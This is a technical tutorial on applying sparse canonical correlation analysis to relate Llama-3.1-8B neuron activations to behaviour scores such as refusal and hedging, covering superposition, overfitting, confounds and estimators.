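# Sparse canonical correlation between model activations and behaviour: when a few neurons are enough, and when superposition prevents it

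## The question, and the ideas needed to follow it

Sparse canonical correlation analysis (sparse CCA) is a method for relating two tables of measurements on the same cases. It looks for a few columns in one table whose weighted sum rises and falls with a weighted sum of columns in the other. Geneticists have used it to link molecular data to disease, and neuroscientists have used it to link brain scans to questionnaire answers. When researchers apply it to a language model, it relates activity inside the network to what the model does.

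Suppose a researcher runs 5,000 prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model from Meta, and records the neurons of one layer. A neuron here is one hidden unit of the layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron), read after its nonlinearity. Each layer has 14,336 of them, so the first table has n = 5,000 rows and p = 14,336 columns. The second table scores the answers to the same prompts on q = 4 behavioural measures: whether the model refused, how long its answer was, how much it hedged, and how far it went along with a mistaken user. The question is whether a few neurons are enough to capture the relation between the two tables. If a dozen are enough, someone could monitor those twelve or try switching them off. If the relation involves thousands, a sparse method still returns a short list, and that list is misleading.

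### What CCA maximises

The idea is old. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2024), in *Canonical Correlation Analysis*, a review of the field, trace it to Jordan in 1875 and Hotelling in 1936. Write x for the p activations on one prompt and y for the q scores, both with their means subtracted. CCA then solves:

maximise u′Σ_xy v, subject to u′Σ_x u = v′Σ_y v = 1

The vector u is a column of p weights, one per neuron, and v is a column of q weights, one per behavioural measure. The prime turns a column into a row, so u′x is a single number, the weighted sum of the activations. Σ_xy is the p-by-q table of covariances between neurons and measures, Σ_x is the table of covariances among the neurons, and Σ_y is the table of covariances among the measures. So u′Σ_xy v is the covariance between the two weighted sums. The constraints fix the variance of each sum at 1, which makes that covariance a correlation.

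The highest value this correlation can reach is the canonical correlation, rho, and the weights that reach it are the canonical vectors. The sums u′x and v′y are called canonical variables. They are easily confused with the canonical vectors, but they have one value per prompt rather than one entry per neuron. Further pairs of vectors can be found whose sums are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, up to the smaller of p and q pairs in total, but the first pair is enough to explain what follows.

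### Why ordinary CCA fails with many neurons

The true covariances are unknown, so the researcher estimates them from the n rows. The usual solution requires the inverse of Σ_x, but the estimated Σ_x has no inverse when p exceeds n (Donnat and Tuzhilina, 2024, *Canonical Correlation Analysis as Reduced Rank Regression in High Dimensions*), and using a pseudo-inverse instead may still give poor weights.

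Each neuron's column is a list of 5,000 numbers, and 14,336 such lists will generally span every possible list of 5,000 numbers. Some weighted sum of neurons therefore reproduces the behaviour scores exactly, and another would reproduce 5,000 coin tosses just as exactly. Every sample canonical correlation equals 1, whether or not the neurons are related to the behaviour. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2023), in *High-dimensional canonical correlation analysis*, note that the largest sample correlation equals 1 whenever the total number of variables, p + q, exceeds the number of samples, n, whatever the true correlation is.

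More rows help, but slowly. Wang, Smallwood and colleagues (2018), in *Finding the needle in high-dimensional haystack*, a tutorial for brain scientists, recommend having more observations than the larger table has variables. An example in *High-dimensional canonical correlation analysis* easily meets that rule, with 8,000 rows and tables of 1,000 and 1,500 columns. The true correlation is 0.7, but the paper's formulas give a sample correlation of about 0.81 and estimated canonical variables about 25 and 28 degrees from the true ones. For two unrelated tables of the same size, the formulas give a top sample correlation of about 0.72, slightly above the true correlation in the example.

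The case where q is small and p is comparable to n matters most here, because there are few behavioural measures and many neurons. Bykhovskaya and Gorin show that in this case the error on the behavioural side vanishes but the error on the neuron side remains. The researcher therefore gets roughly the right combination of behaviours but the wrong combination of neurons, even though the analysis was meant to identify the neurons.

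### With one behavioural measure, CCA is regression

When q = 1, there is only one behaviour score, so v only rescales it. Kessler and Levina (2023), in *Computational Inference for Directions in Canonical Correlation Analysis*, explain that the weights that maximise the correlation are then proportional to the ordinary least-squares weights from regressing the score on the neurons. Rho is the regression's multiple correlation coefficient, the square root of R². In interpretability research, a linear probe is a linear model that predicts some property from a network's activations. A least-squares probe restricted to a few neurons is therefore the simplest case of sparse CCA, and much of what is known about such probes also applies to sparse CCA.

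With several behavioural measures, CCA can still be read as a kind of regression. Gao, Ma and Zhou (2014), in *Sparse CCA*, write it as v′y = rho · u′x + noise, where the noise has variance 1 − rho². This has the form of a regression of v′y on the neurons, but v is unknown, so the analysis has to find the blend of behaviours that the neurons predict best at the same time as it fits the prediction. CCA is useful when several measures are imperfect readings of something shared and nobody knows in advance how to weight them. A researcher who already knows which behaviour matters has little reason to add the extra unknown.

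### What sparsity claims about the network

Sparse CCA forces or penalises most of the weights to zero. The coordinates whose true weights are nonzero form the support, which has size s_u on the neuron side and s_v on the behaviour side. For a single pair of canonical vectors, the model that Gao and colleagues study assumes

Σ_xy = rho · Σ_x u v′ Σ_y

with only s_u of the p entries of u, and s_v of the q entries of v, different from zero. This says less than it may seem to. A neuron with zero weight can still correlate with the behaviour, because Σ_x u is generally nonzero in places where u is zero. Such a neuron correlates with the behaviour only by way of its correlation with neurons in the support. The assumption is that once someone knows the activations of those s_u neurons, the other p − s_u add nothing to the best linear prediction.

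Sparsity is an assumption about the data, and it can be false. In the stock-market data that Bykhovskaya and Gorin analyse, most weights in the leading canonical variables are positive and of similar size, and they judge sparsity implausible there. On the behaviour side, the assumption may not be useful either. Donnat and Tuzhilina argue that when one table is small, assuming sparsity on that side has limited benefit and makes the problem harder statistically and computationally, so their method imposes it only on the wide table. For neurons and behaviour, the sparsity level that matters most is therefore s_u, on the neuron side.

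Whether a relation is sparse also depends on the choice of coordinates. Rho depends only on which weighted sums are available, so applying an invertible linear map to the neurons does not change it. The same map can, however, increase the number of nonzero weights from one to p. A claim of sparsity is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the coordinates.

### Predicting, finding the neurons, and showing cause

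People run these analyses with three different aims, and success at one does not deliver the others.

For prediction, the fitted sum u′x only needs to track the behaviour on new prompts. Gao and colleagues use a similar measure of error, the expected squared difference between the estimated and the true canonical variable on a new observation.

Support recovery, which means finding the right neurons, is a stricter goal than accurate prediction. If two neurons fire almost identically but only one belongs to the support, swapping one for the other barely changes any prediction but gets the support wrong. Kessler and Levina describe inference on the individual weights as an elusive goal, far less developed than inference on the correlations. Wang and colleagues go further and call CCA a suboptimal choice for making strong statements about single variables.

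Showing that the neurons cause the behaviour requires an intervention, since a neuron can accompany a behaviour without contributing to it. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran such interventions in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They found groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B using gradients, which estimate each neuron's influence on the model's next word, rather than correlation with a behaviour table. One group has six neurons, spread over six layers, that favour words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". Setting these six to zero shifted the model's next-word probabilities by a median KL divergence of 4.99 (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, where zero means no change). When the researchers instead kept the six, together with four neurons that matter on a large share of all prompts, and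 zeroed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, the median divergence was only 0.053.

Those six neurons are close to the ideal result of a sparse analysis. Removing any one of them did almost no damage, though, so testing neurons one at a time would have missed the group. Groups of at most 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on only 10.3% of held-out prompts. On the rest, the computation may be dense, or the search may have missed a small group; the results are consistent with either.

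### Features, privileged bases and superposition

A simple relation between activations and behaviour can still need many neurons, depending on how the network represents features. A layer with only two neurons can be drawn on a sheet of paper, with one neuron as the horizontal axis and the other as the vertical axis. Each prompt is a dot on the sheet. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French", that the network represents as a direction. The more strongly the property holds, the further the dot moves in that direction. If the direction for French lies along the horizontal axis and the direction for "the user is angry" lies along the vertical axis, each feature has its own neuron, and a behaviour that follows anger needs one nonzero weight.

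Turning both arrows by 30 degrees leaves the two features at right angles and perfectly separable, but reading off anger now takes both neurons. In a layer of 14,336 neurons, a similar turn can spread one feature over all of them. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) sets this case aside as trivial because the geometry has not changed. It matters for sparse CCA, though, because the support can grow from one neuron to every neuron without any superposition.

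Superposition begins when a third arrow is added to the sheet, because there are then more features than neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a small network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring arrows are then 72 degrees apart, so one unit of a feature also registers as 0.31 units of each neighbour. This interference causes little error because two features are seldom active together. Turning the sheet can no longer line up every arrow with its own axis, because there are five arrows and only two axes.

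Whether feature directions tend to lie along the coordinate axes depends on the architecture. An MLP layer applies its nonlinearity to each neuron separately, which encourages features to align with individual neurons. Elhage and colleagues call such coordinates a privileged basis. The transformer's residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to, has no privileged basis. An engineer could rotate it and undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and the same model would have entirely different coordinates. Looking for a few special coordinates therefore makes little sense in the residual stream. It does make sense in an MLP layer, though features aren't guaranteed to align with neurons.

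A support of several neurons is poor evidence of superposition by itself, because features perfectly aligned with neurons can also produce one. Olah describes a code with one neuron for each pair of colour and shape (red circle, red square, blue circle and so on). A linear probe can detect "red" by adding up all the red neurons, although this network has no feature for red. The weights spread over several neurons because the behavioural measure depends only on colour, while each neuron represents a combination of colour and shape.

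Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, are not proof of superposition. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This constraint rules out superposition, yet individual neurons were still polysemantic.

Superposition also has an older meaning. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) quotes Smolensky's 1990 definition, under which a representation is superposed if the code for "A and B" is the sum of the codes for A and for B. The two turned arrows already satisfy this definition. From here on, superposition always means more features than neurons.

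One response to superposition is to leave the neurons behind and look for coordinates that match the features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation vector as a few active entries of a longer vector. In the notation of Bricken and colleagues,

x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x) d_i

where b is a constant offset, each d_i is a direction in activation space, and f_i(x) says how strongly that direction is present. Training penalises the reconstruction error and also the total size of the f_i, which pushes most of them to zero. Each entry of the longer vector is a latent, and the hope is that it stands for one feature. Bricken and colleagues rewrote a layer of 512 neurons with between 512 and 131,072 latents, using 8 billion activation vectors for training. On the sheet of paper, a successful SAE would supply five latents where there had been two neurons, and a behaviour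 that follows anger could once again need a single weight.

### Two senses of "cross-dataset alignment"

People use "cross-dataset alignment" for two different findings. In the first sense, the two datasets are the two tables, and alignment is the correlation between them on the same prompts, which rho measures. Lepori and Kay (2026) use the word this way in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, where they study "model-brain alignment", the match between a language model's representations and human brain responses to language. Neither sense concerns whether an AI system shares human values.

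In the second sense, the datasets are two collections of prompts, and the question is whether a relation found in the first also holds in the other. The researcher keeps u and v fixed, builds both tables for the new prompts, and correlates the two weighted sums. Wang and colleagues describe the same check for brain data, with new people in place of new prompts. The two senses can give very different results. With 14,336 neurons and 5,000 prompts, the fitted correlation between activations and coin tosses is 1, but with fresh prompts and fresh tosses it should fall to about zero. Fitting new weights on the second collection would not replace this check, because the new fit could find a relation that involves different neurons.

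## Building the activation table and the behaviour table

Before fitting anything, the researcher must decide what each row represents, where in the network to read the activations that form the columns, and which behaviours to score. Each choice can raise or lower the correlation without any change to the network.

### What counts as a row

In the simplest case, each row is a prompt, with one set of activations and the scores of the model's answer. A row can also be a stimulus that people have responded to, such as a sentence with a measured reading time. Lepori and Kay's comparison of language models with human brains depends on shared stimuli like these. Such tables tend to be short because each row takes human time to collect. Finally, a row can be a sampled response, so a prompt that the model answers twenty times gets twenty rows.

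When a prompt is sampled twenty times, each response can have its own row. If the activations come from the end of the prompt, all twenty rows have identical neuron columns, because the network computes those activations before it samples the first word. The extra responses then add information about the behaviour but not about the neurons, so it is better to average their scores into one row. If the activations come from the response itself, the rows differ, but the activations also reflect words the network has already written. A neuron that responds to "sorry" will then correlate with refusal even if it played no part in producing the refusal.

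If every token is a row, 5,000 prompts of 200 tokens supply a million rows, but the rows from one prompt are far from independent. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) projected the activations at one position onto those at earlier positions and found that the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance. The dimensionality of the activations also rose steadily along the text, so activations at the tenth and hundredth tokens do not come from the same distribution. In the behaviour table, the researcher would also have to copy each prompt's single refusal score onto all 200 of its tokens.

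Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the standard measure of the damage:

design effect = 1 + ICC × (k − 1)

Here k is the average number of rows per prompt, and ICC, the intra-class correlation, is the share of the variance that lies between prompts. Dividing the number of rows by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent rows that would estimate an average equally well. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, has 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. With an ICC of 0.171, its design effect is 5.15 and its effective sample size is about 1,716. Confidence intervals that ignored the clustering would be about 2.3 times too narrow.

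Even 1,716 would be too high an effective sample size for CCA. The design effect applies to estimating an average, but the neuron weights depend on the number of distinct activation vectors. Reading 350 prompts at their last token gives only 350 such vectors per model.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses a stricter convention and treats a prompt, its paraphrases and every answer to them as one cluster, which reduces 195 nominal observations to 75 in one analysis. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) instead keeps the separate scores and adjusts the standard error for the correlation within clusters. In a CCA, the researcher can average each cluster into one row, or keep the rows separate without splitting any cluster between the training and test data.

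The rows cannot be different models when the columns are neurons, because column 512 has to mean the same thing in every row, and neuron 512 of a Llama model has no counterpart in a Qwen model. The numbering is arbitrary even within one architecture, since shuffling the hidden units of an MLP layer, along with their weights, leaves the model's output unchanged. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026) can use 50 models as rows because its columns are 45 questionnaires, which mean the same thing for every model.

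### Where to read the activations

Activations can be read at three places in a layer of Llama-3.1-8B: the MLP's 14,336 hidden units, the MLP output and the residual stream. A weight matrix W mixes the hidden units into the MLP output, which has 4,096 numbers, and the layer adds that output to the residual stream, which also has 4,096.

If h is the vector of hidden units, the MLP output is Wh. Any weighted sum of the output, a′Wh, is also a weighted sum of the hidden units, with weights W′a. With unlimited data, the highest correlation with behaviour is therefore at least as high for the hidden units as for the MLP output. But W′a will usually have few zeros, so a relation that involves only one coordinate of the output may involve thousands of hidden units.

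For a sparse analysis, MLP hidden units are the sensible default for the columns of the activation table, because they form a privileged basis and circuit-finding experiments have needed fewer of them than of MLP outputs. The residual stream has no privileged basis, but it may predict behaviour better because it also includes what attention and earlier layers have computed. Sparse autoencoder latents are another option.

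### Pooling over tokens

Each prompt has many tokens, but its row in the activation table holds only one number per neuron. One solution is to record the activations at the last token before the answer, when the network has processed the whole prompt. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (Hsu, Chou and Chen, 2026) does this for questionnaire items that the model answers with a digit. Its prompts end with a space after "Answer:" because otherwise the colon and the digit can merge into a single token.

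The other common solution is to average over tokens. This works well for a property that persists through the prompt, such as its language, but it dilutes one that appears at a single word. The amount of dilution depends on the model. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) reports that the top 5% of positions hold 14–16% of the variance across positions in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, but 68.4% in Mistral-7B. The paper is about compressing models by merging similar layers. For Qwen and Llama, averaging over positions gave better compressed models than keeping every position, but for Mistral it gave worse ones.

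The text around a word also affects which layer best matches behaviour. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, compared eight models' judgements about 5,000 nouns with the models' hidden states for the same nouns. When the noun appeared in a short question about its meaning, or in the task instructions, the match was best about 30% of the way through the network. When they averaged the noun's activations over 50 natural sentences, the match was best about 72% of the way through. A claim that a behaviour is "represented in layer 20" may therefore depend a good deal on how the researcher extracted the activations.

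Leaving out the first token is usually wise, whatever the pooling rule. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) finds that a few coordinates of that token's representation have values orders of magnitude above the rest. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that these coordinates are fixed and depend little on the input. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) notes that such large values also occur at delimiters.

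Averaging a coordinate over tokens turns a spike at the first token into a confound. Suppose the coordinate is 400 at the first token and near zero everywhere else. Its average is about 20 in a 20-token prompt and about 2 in a 200-token prompt. The average therefore depends on prompt length, and it will correlate with any behaviour that varies with length.

### What standardising does

Standardising a column means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In ordinary CCA, the division doesn't affect the correlations, because the weights adjust to compensate. Sparse CCA penalises large weights, so without standardisation it favours units with large values, which need only small weights, whether or not they are informative. Standardising removes that advantage, but it also scales up the slight fluctuations of a huge, nearly constant coordinate until they have the same variance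 as any other column.

Rarely active units cause a different problem. A unit that equals 1 on five of 5,000 prompts and 0 on the rest has a standard deviation of about 0.032, so after standardising, its value on those five prompts is about 32. A fitting procedure can then overfit by using the unit's weight to match just those five rows. But even if the behaviour score really is three standard deviations higher on those prompts, the unit's correlation with the behaviour is only about 0.09, so a neuron that matters a great deal when it fires can still contribute almost nothing to rho.

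I would be cautious about any weight that rests on so few rows. -- 

A simple safeguard is to drop units that fire on fewer than some fixed number of rows, and to choose that number before looking at the behaviour scores. If the rare cases are the interesting ones, the researcher needs more prompts that trigger them.

### Which behaviours to score

The behaviour table can hold the model's own behaviour, such as errors, refusals or agreement with a mistaken user. It can also hold people's behaviour on the same stimuli, such as ratings, reading times or similarity judgements. Data on the model's behaviour can lead to an intervention on the neurons. No neuron in a language model causes a person's reading time, so human data cannot lead directly to an intervention and can only show whether the network encodes something that people also respond to.

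Two measures of what seems to be the same behaviour can differ greatly in how well they match the activations. Schiekiera and colleagues gave their models two word-association tasks. In forced choice, the model picked the two words most related to a cue from 16 candidates. In free association, it produced five words of its own. Both tasks yielded a little over 600 usable associations per cue. The researchers correlated the similarities between words in the behaviour with those in the hidden states. The correlation averaged 0.43 for forced choice and 0.18 for free association. They attribute the gap to the response format, because forced choice covers every pair of words, while free answers are spread over an open vocabulary and seldom overlap.

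Adding more measures to the behaviour table may provide little new information. Plisiecki and colleagues reduced each of their 45 questionnaires to one score per model and ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of the scores that capture the most variance. The first component accounted for 47.1% of the variance and the second for 12.0%. Scores on empathy, mindfulness and emotion regulation each correlated with the first component at 0.93 or more in absolute value. The researchers interpret this component partly as a readiness to claim inner experience and partly as a tendency to give socially desirable answers.

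Entering those three scores as separate behaviours would largely mean entering one behaviour three times, and CCA could divide the weight among them almost arbitrarily. The 47.1% describes differences between models, so the figure may be quite different for prompts given to a single model. Running the same component analysis on the behaviour table takes minutes and gives the figure for that data.

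### Reliability and the correction for attenuation

The reliability of a measure is the share of its variance that repeats when someone measures the same rows again. Low reliability shrinks correlations, an effect known as attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

The activations on a fixed prompt are the same every time, apart from rounding, so their reliability is close to 1. If the behaviour score has a reliability of 0.64, the highest observable correlation is √0.64 = 0.8, even for neurons that track the underlying behaviour perfectly. A true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.4. Dividing the observed correlation by 0.8 corrects for this attenuation.

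Human measures often fall below that level. *How measurement noise limits the accuracy of brain-behaviour predictions* estimates that the reliability of 36 behavioural measures ranges from 0.25 to 0.89, with a median of 0.63. The more reliable measures were easier to predict from brain scans, with a correlation of 0.62 between reliability and prediction accuracy.

Language models' sampled answers are also noisy. Plisiecki and colleagues found that models gave the same answer to an identical item 70.5% of the time, and the two sets of answers correlated at 0.55. The average over 35 repeated items correlated at 0.915 with the average over their repeats. These figures concern differences between models, so they are only a rough guide to differences between prompts.

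Repeated answers that count for little as extra rows can be valuable in an average. The reliability of the mean of k answers is

k × ICC / (1 + ICC × (k − 1))

and the denominator is the design effect from before. With the ICC of 0.171 from *The Granularity Gap*, a single answer has a ceiling of √0.171, or 0.41. The mean of 25 answers has a reliability of 0.84 and a ceiling of 0.92. The responses in that audit came from eight model variants under three conditions, so another study would need its own ICC.

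The correction is only as accurate as the reliability estimate. Hsu and colleagues faced this problem with questionnaires from 272 Taiwanese students, who had completed seven psychological scales with 16 subscales. Each prompt contained one student's answers on one scale, and the model had to answer the other scales as that student would. The researchers tested 14 variants of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 and compared the correlations among subscales in the models' answers with those in the students' answers. When a model's correlations are plotted against the students', a slope above 1 means that the model exaggerates the human correlations, as the larger models did.

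Part of the exaggeration could be an artefact, because unreliable answers weaken the students' correlations. Hsu and colleagues therefore corrected the human correlations using Cronbach's alpha, which estimates a scale's reliability from the agreement among its items. For models with at least 7 billion parameters, correcting by whole scale left slopes of 1.19 to 1.39. Correcting by subscale lowered the average to 0.79, which would mean the models understate the human correlations. But several subscales had only two items, and one of these had an alpha of 0.30. Alpha is unstable with so few items, and when it is too low, the correction is too large.

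It is safer to report the uncorrected correlation alongside the corrected one. Correcting an overfitted correlation is meaningless. For example, dividing a chance correlation of 1 by 0.8 gives 1.25, but a correlation cannot exceed 1.

### Correlation that the pipeline adds

Noise can also inflate results. Hsu and colleagues trained probes on nine of the models to predict item scores from the residual stream at the last token, using ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large weights. They then computed the correlations among the predicted scores. The slopes ran from 1.38 to 1.77 for the predicted scores and from 0.52 to 1.53 for the models' actual answers. On its face, this suggests that small models' activations encode an exaggerated version of the human pattern that does not appear in their answers.

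To test the probe, the researchers built synthetic activations from scores with known correlations, so that the correct slope was 1. The pipeline returned 1.03 to 1.11 when the signal was ten times as strong as the noise, and 1.39 to 1.56 when that ratio was reversed. This is probably because the penalty makes the predictions for different scores rely on the same few strong directions, so the predictions resemble each other more than the scores do. Much of the apparent exaggeration could therefore come from the probe. However, the activations did carry information about individual students, since shuffling which activations belonged to which student in Llama 8B Instruct cut the slope from 1.70 to 0.25. Sparse CCA also uses penalties, so it is worth running the same synthetic check on it.

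Li and Liu (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, applied ordinary CCA to a small recurrent network that had learned to navigate mazes. The activation table held the network's 128 hidden units, and the behaviour table held the path it took, drawn as a grey-scale image of 441 pixels. With 4,000 samples, each of the first ten canonical correlations exceeded 0.8.

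Under the formulas that Bykhovskaya and Gorin use, two unrelated tables of this size with independent rows would have a top sample correlation of about 0.50 by chance. The ten correlations above 0.8 are much higher. However, the agent repeated the same loops through a maze, so the samples are probably not independent, and chance alone could produce correlations higher than 0.50. Li and Liu don't report correlations on held-out data.

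Their control, a partly randomised network, is hard to interpret. The text gives its correlations as 0.1 to 0.2, lower than chance alone should produce for the leading pairs, but a figure caption describes the first few as strong. The control network still had to produce specific actions, which might explain a few strong correlations with the path. The interventions are better evidence. Injecting hidden states from the best paths cut the typical time to settle on a route from about 250 steps to about 50. This improvement remained when Li and Liu randomised all but the selected dimensions, but disappeared when they randomised the selected ones.

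### Prompt length, topic and other confounds

A confound is a variable that affects both tables but isn't what the researcher wants to study. For example, long prompts may produce more hedging and also shift many averaged activations. Medical prompts may produce more refusals and also activate neurons that respond to medical vocabulary. The best remedy is to choose prompts so that length and topic don't vary with the behaviour.

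Where that is impossible, a good first check is to predict the behaviour from the confound alone. *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* (Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2022) does this for a test of fluid intelligence. Predictions from brain scans had an average error of 4.10 points, compared with 4.03 for predictions from age alone. If prompt length predicts hedging as well as 14,336 neurons do, there is little reason to interpret the neurons.

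The usual way to remove a confound z is to regress each column of the activation table X on it and keep what is left:

ŵ = (z′z)⁻¹ z′X, then X_clean = X − zŵ

The researcher should estimate ŵ on the training rows only and then apply it to both the training and test rows. *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* contrasts this with regression on the whole dataset, which leaks information from the test rows. In a simulation by Chyzhyk and colleagues, regression on all the rows also removed a real relation.

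The same rule applies to every other quantity estimated from the data, including the means and standard deviations used to standardise it. When Schiekiera and colleagues predicted the hidden-state similarities of unseen words, they centred the activations using only the training words. They also dropped a weighting scheme for the behaviour counts because its totals would have included the test words.

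Regressing out a confound can remove too much signal when the confound is closely related to the behaviour. Chyzhyk and colleagues predicted people's ages from brain scans, with head movement as the confound. After they regressed out movement on the training rows, the error was 8.23 years, worse than the 7.12 they got with shuffled ages. When they instead left the scans unadjusted and chose test sets in which age and movement were unrelated, the error was 5.08 years, against 7.26 for shuffled ages, so the scans carried information about age beyond movement. For prompts, the equivalent is a test set in which long and short prompts are equally likely to produce hedging. For a categorical confound, such as topic, Chyzhyk and colleagues recommend that no category appear in both the training and test sets.

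Removing a confound can also introduce the confound it is meant to take out, as *Confound-leakage* (Hamdan, Love and colleagues, 2023) showed. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* describes the risk as greatest when the confound correlates strongly with the target and there are many features, as there usually are when the features are neurons. The warning sign is that prediction improves after the removal.

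This can happen with rarely active units. On a prompt where such a unit is zero, subtracting zŵ leaves −zŵ, a rescaled copy of prompt length. Linear CCA is partly protected because, on the training rows, every cleaned column has zero correlation with length, and so does every weighted sum of those columns. A nonlinear step after the cleaning removes that protection.

Some variables should not be regressed out. Hedges make answers longer, so regressing answer length out of a hedging score would also remove some of the variation in hedging.

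## Choosing and running an estimator

An estimator is an algorithm that computes weights from the two tables. Estimators differ most in how they treat correlations among the neurons, which can determine whether an important neuron gets a nonzero weight.

Below, X is the activation table and Y is the behaviour table, both standardised. A hat marks a covariance estimated from the rows. The penalty strength is τ, although several of the papers call it ρ.

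### Penalised matrix decomposition

The best-known method is also the simplest. Witten, Tibshirani and Hastie (2009), in *A penalized matrix decomposition*, solve

maximise u′X′Yv, subject to ‖u‖₂ ≤ 1, ‖v‖₂ ≤ 1, ‖u‖₁ ≤ c₁, ‖v‖₁ ≤ c₂

Here ‖u‖₂ is the length of u (the square root of its summed squares) and ‖u‖₁ is the sum of its absolute weights. The limits on ‖u‖₁ and ‖v‖₁ push weights to exactly zero. The method also limits the length of u, whereas ordinary CCA fixes the variance of the weighted sum, u′Σ̂_x u. This amounts to replacing Σ̂_x with the identity matrix, so the method treats the neurons as uncorrelated with each other, and does the same for the behaviours.

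This makes the algorithm very short. With v held fixed, the best u is

u ← S(X′Yv, Δ) / ‖S(X′Yv, Δ)‖₂

The function S is soft-thresholding, which moves every entry towards zero by Δ and stops at zero. With Δ = 0.2, the entries 0.5, −0.3 and 0.1 become 0.3, −0.1 and 0. A binary search finds the Δ that brings ‖u‖₁ down to c₁. The algorithm then holds u fixed, updates v in the same way, and repeats both updates until the weights converge.

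Each round improves the objective, but the algorithm may stop at a local optimum. Running it from several starting points helps guard against this and takes little extra compute. Witten and colleagues start from the leading singular vector of the data, whereas *A constrained singular value decomposition method that integrates sparsity and orthogonality* gives the same loop with a random start.

The tuning parameters are c₁, which can range from 1 to √p, and c₂, which can range from 1 to √q. A vector of length 1 with s nonzero weights has ‖u‖₁ of at most √s. When both limits on u are binding, at least c₁² neurons therefore have nonzero weights. Selecting no more than twelve neurons then requires c₁ below about 3.5.

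The method takes very little compute. With four behaviours, the researcher computes the 14,336 by 4 matrix X′Y once, and each round multiplies it by a short vector. The R package *Penalized Multivariate Analysis* (2024) implements the method.

When there is only one behavioural measure, v drops out and a single update is enough. The method subtracts Δ from each neuron's own correlation with the behaviour and discards any result below zero, so it ranks the neurons individually.

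### A neuron that this method cannot find

Suppose f1 and f2 are independent features, each with variance 1. Neuron 1 carries f1 + f2, neuron 2 carries f2, and the behaviour is f1. Subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1 reproduces the behaviour, so the true canonical vector is (1, −1) and rho is 1.

The covariances lead to the same answer. The neurons have variances of 2 and 1 and a covariance of 1 with each other. Their covariances with the behaviour are 1 and 0. Least squares gives

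u = Σ_x⁻¹ Σ_xy, where Σ_x⁻¹ has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), and Σ_xy = (1, 0)′

so u = (1, −1)′. Penalised matrix decomposition uses the identity matrix in place of Σ_x, which leaves (1, 0). It keeps only neuron 1, whose correlation with the behaviour is 1/√2, or 0.71. Half of the behaviour's variance goes unexplained.

Neuron 2 is missing because it has no correlation of its own with the behaviour. Raising c₁ doesn't add it, since soft-thresholding zero gives zero, and collecting more prompts only moves the sample correlation closer to zero. Neuron 2 is what statisticians call a suppressor, a variable that is useful because it cancels something irrelevant in another predictor. The method can also wrongly keep a neuron that correlates with the behaviour only through another neuron.

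Witten and colleagues defend the simplification by saying that treating covariances as diagonal has worked well in other high-dimensional problems. It also worked in their breast cancer data, which had 89 samples and 19,672 gene measurements. They related gene activity to changes in DNA copy number on chromosome 1, using a variant with a smoothness penalty on the DNA side. All 23 genes it selected lay on chromosome 1, although it could choose from the whole genome. But extra copies of a gene tend to raise that gene's activity, so the relevant genes were individually correlated with copy number, whereas neurons that share features may not be individually correlated with behaviour.

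### A convex program followed by a regression

Gao and colleagues keep the sample covariances in their method, CoLaR (convex program with group-lasso refinement). The obstacle is that u and v multiply each other in the objective, so an algorithm that alternates between them can get stuck. CoLaR avoids this by treating the whole p-by-q matrix F = uv′ as one unknown. The first stage solves

maximise Σ_ij (Σ̂_xy)_ij F_ij − τ Σ_ij |F_ij|

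subject to a limit on the matrix Σ̂_x^(1/2) F Σ̂_y^(1/2). To state the limit requires the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each a column times a row, with a singular value that gives the size of the piece. For one canonical pair, the singular values may add up to at most 1. This is the smallest convex set that contains every solution of the right form, and in a convex problem any local optimum is a global one.

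The second stage takes the leading right singular vector of F as a provisional v. The blend of behaviours Yv is now an ordinary column of numbers, and finding u becomes a regression:

minimise u′Σ̂_x u − 2u′Σ̂_xy v + τ_u Σ_j |u_j|

This regression is the lasso, which is least squares with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. With several canonical pairs, each neuron has a row of weights, one per pair. The group lasso penalises the Euclidean length of each row, so it keeps or drops a neuron for all pairs together. A last step rescales u so that the weighted sum has variance 1, and the same regression with the tables swapped refines v.

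Gao and colleagues describe a procedure that splits the data into three batches, but they need the split only for their proofs. In their simulations, reusing the whole dataset at every step gave satisfactory results, and the second stage improved the estimates considerably.

CoLaR has two penalties to tune. In theory, the first should be proportional to √(log(p + q)/n), which is about 0.044 for 5,000 prompts and 14,336 neurons. But the multiplier depends on unknown properties of the true covariances, so in practice the penalty has to be chosen using the data.

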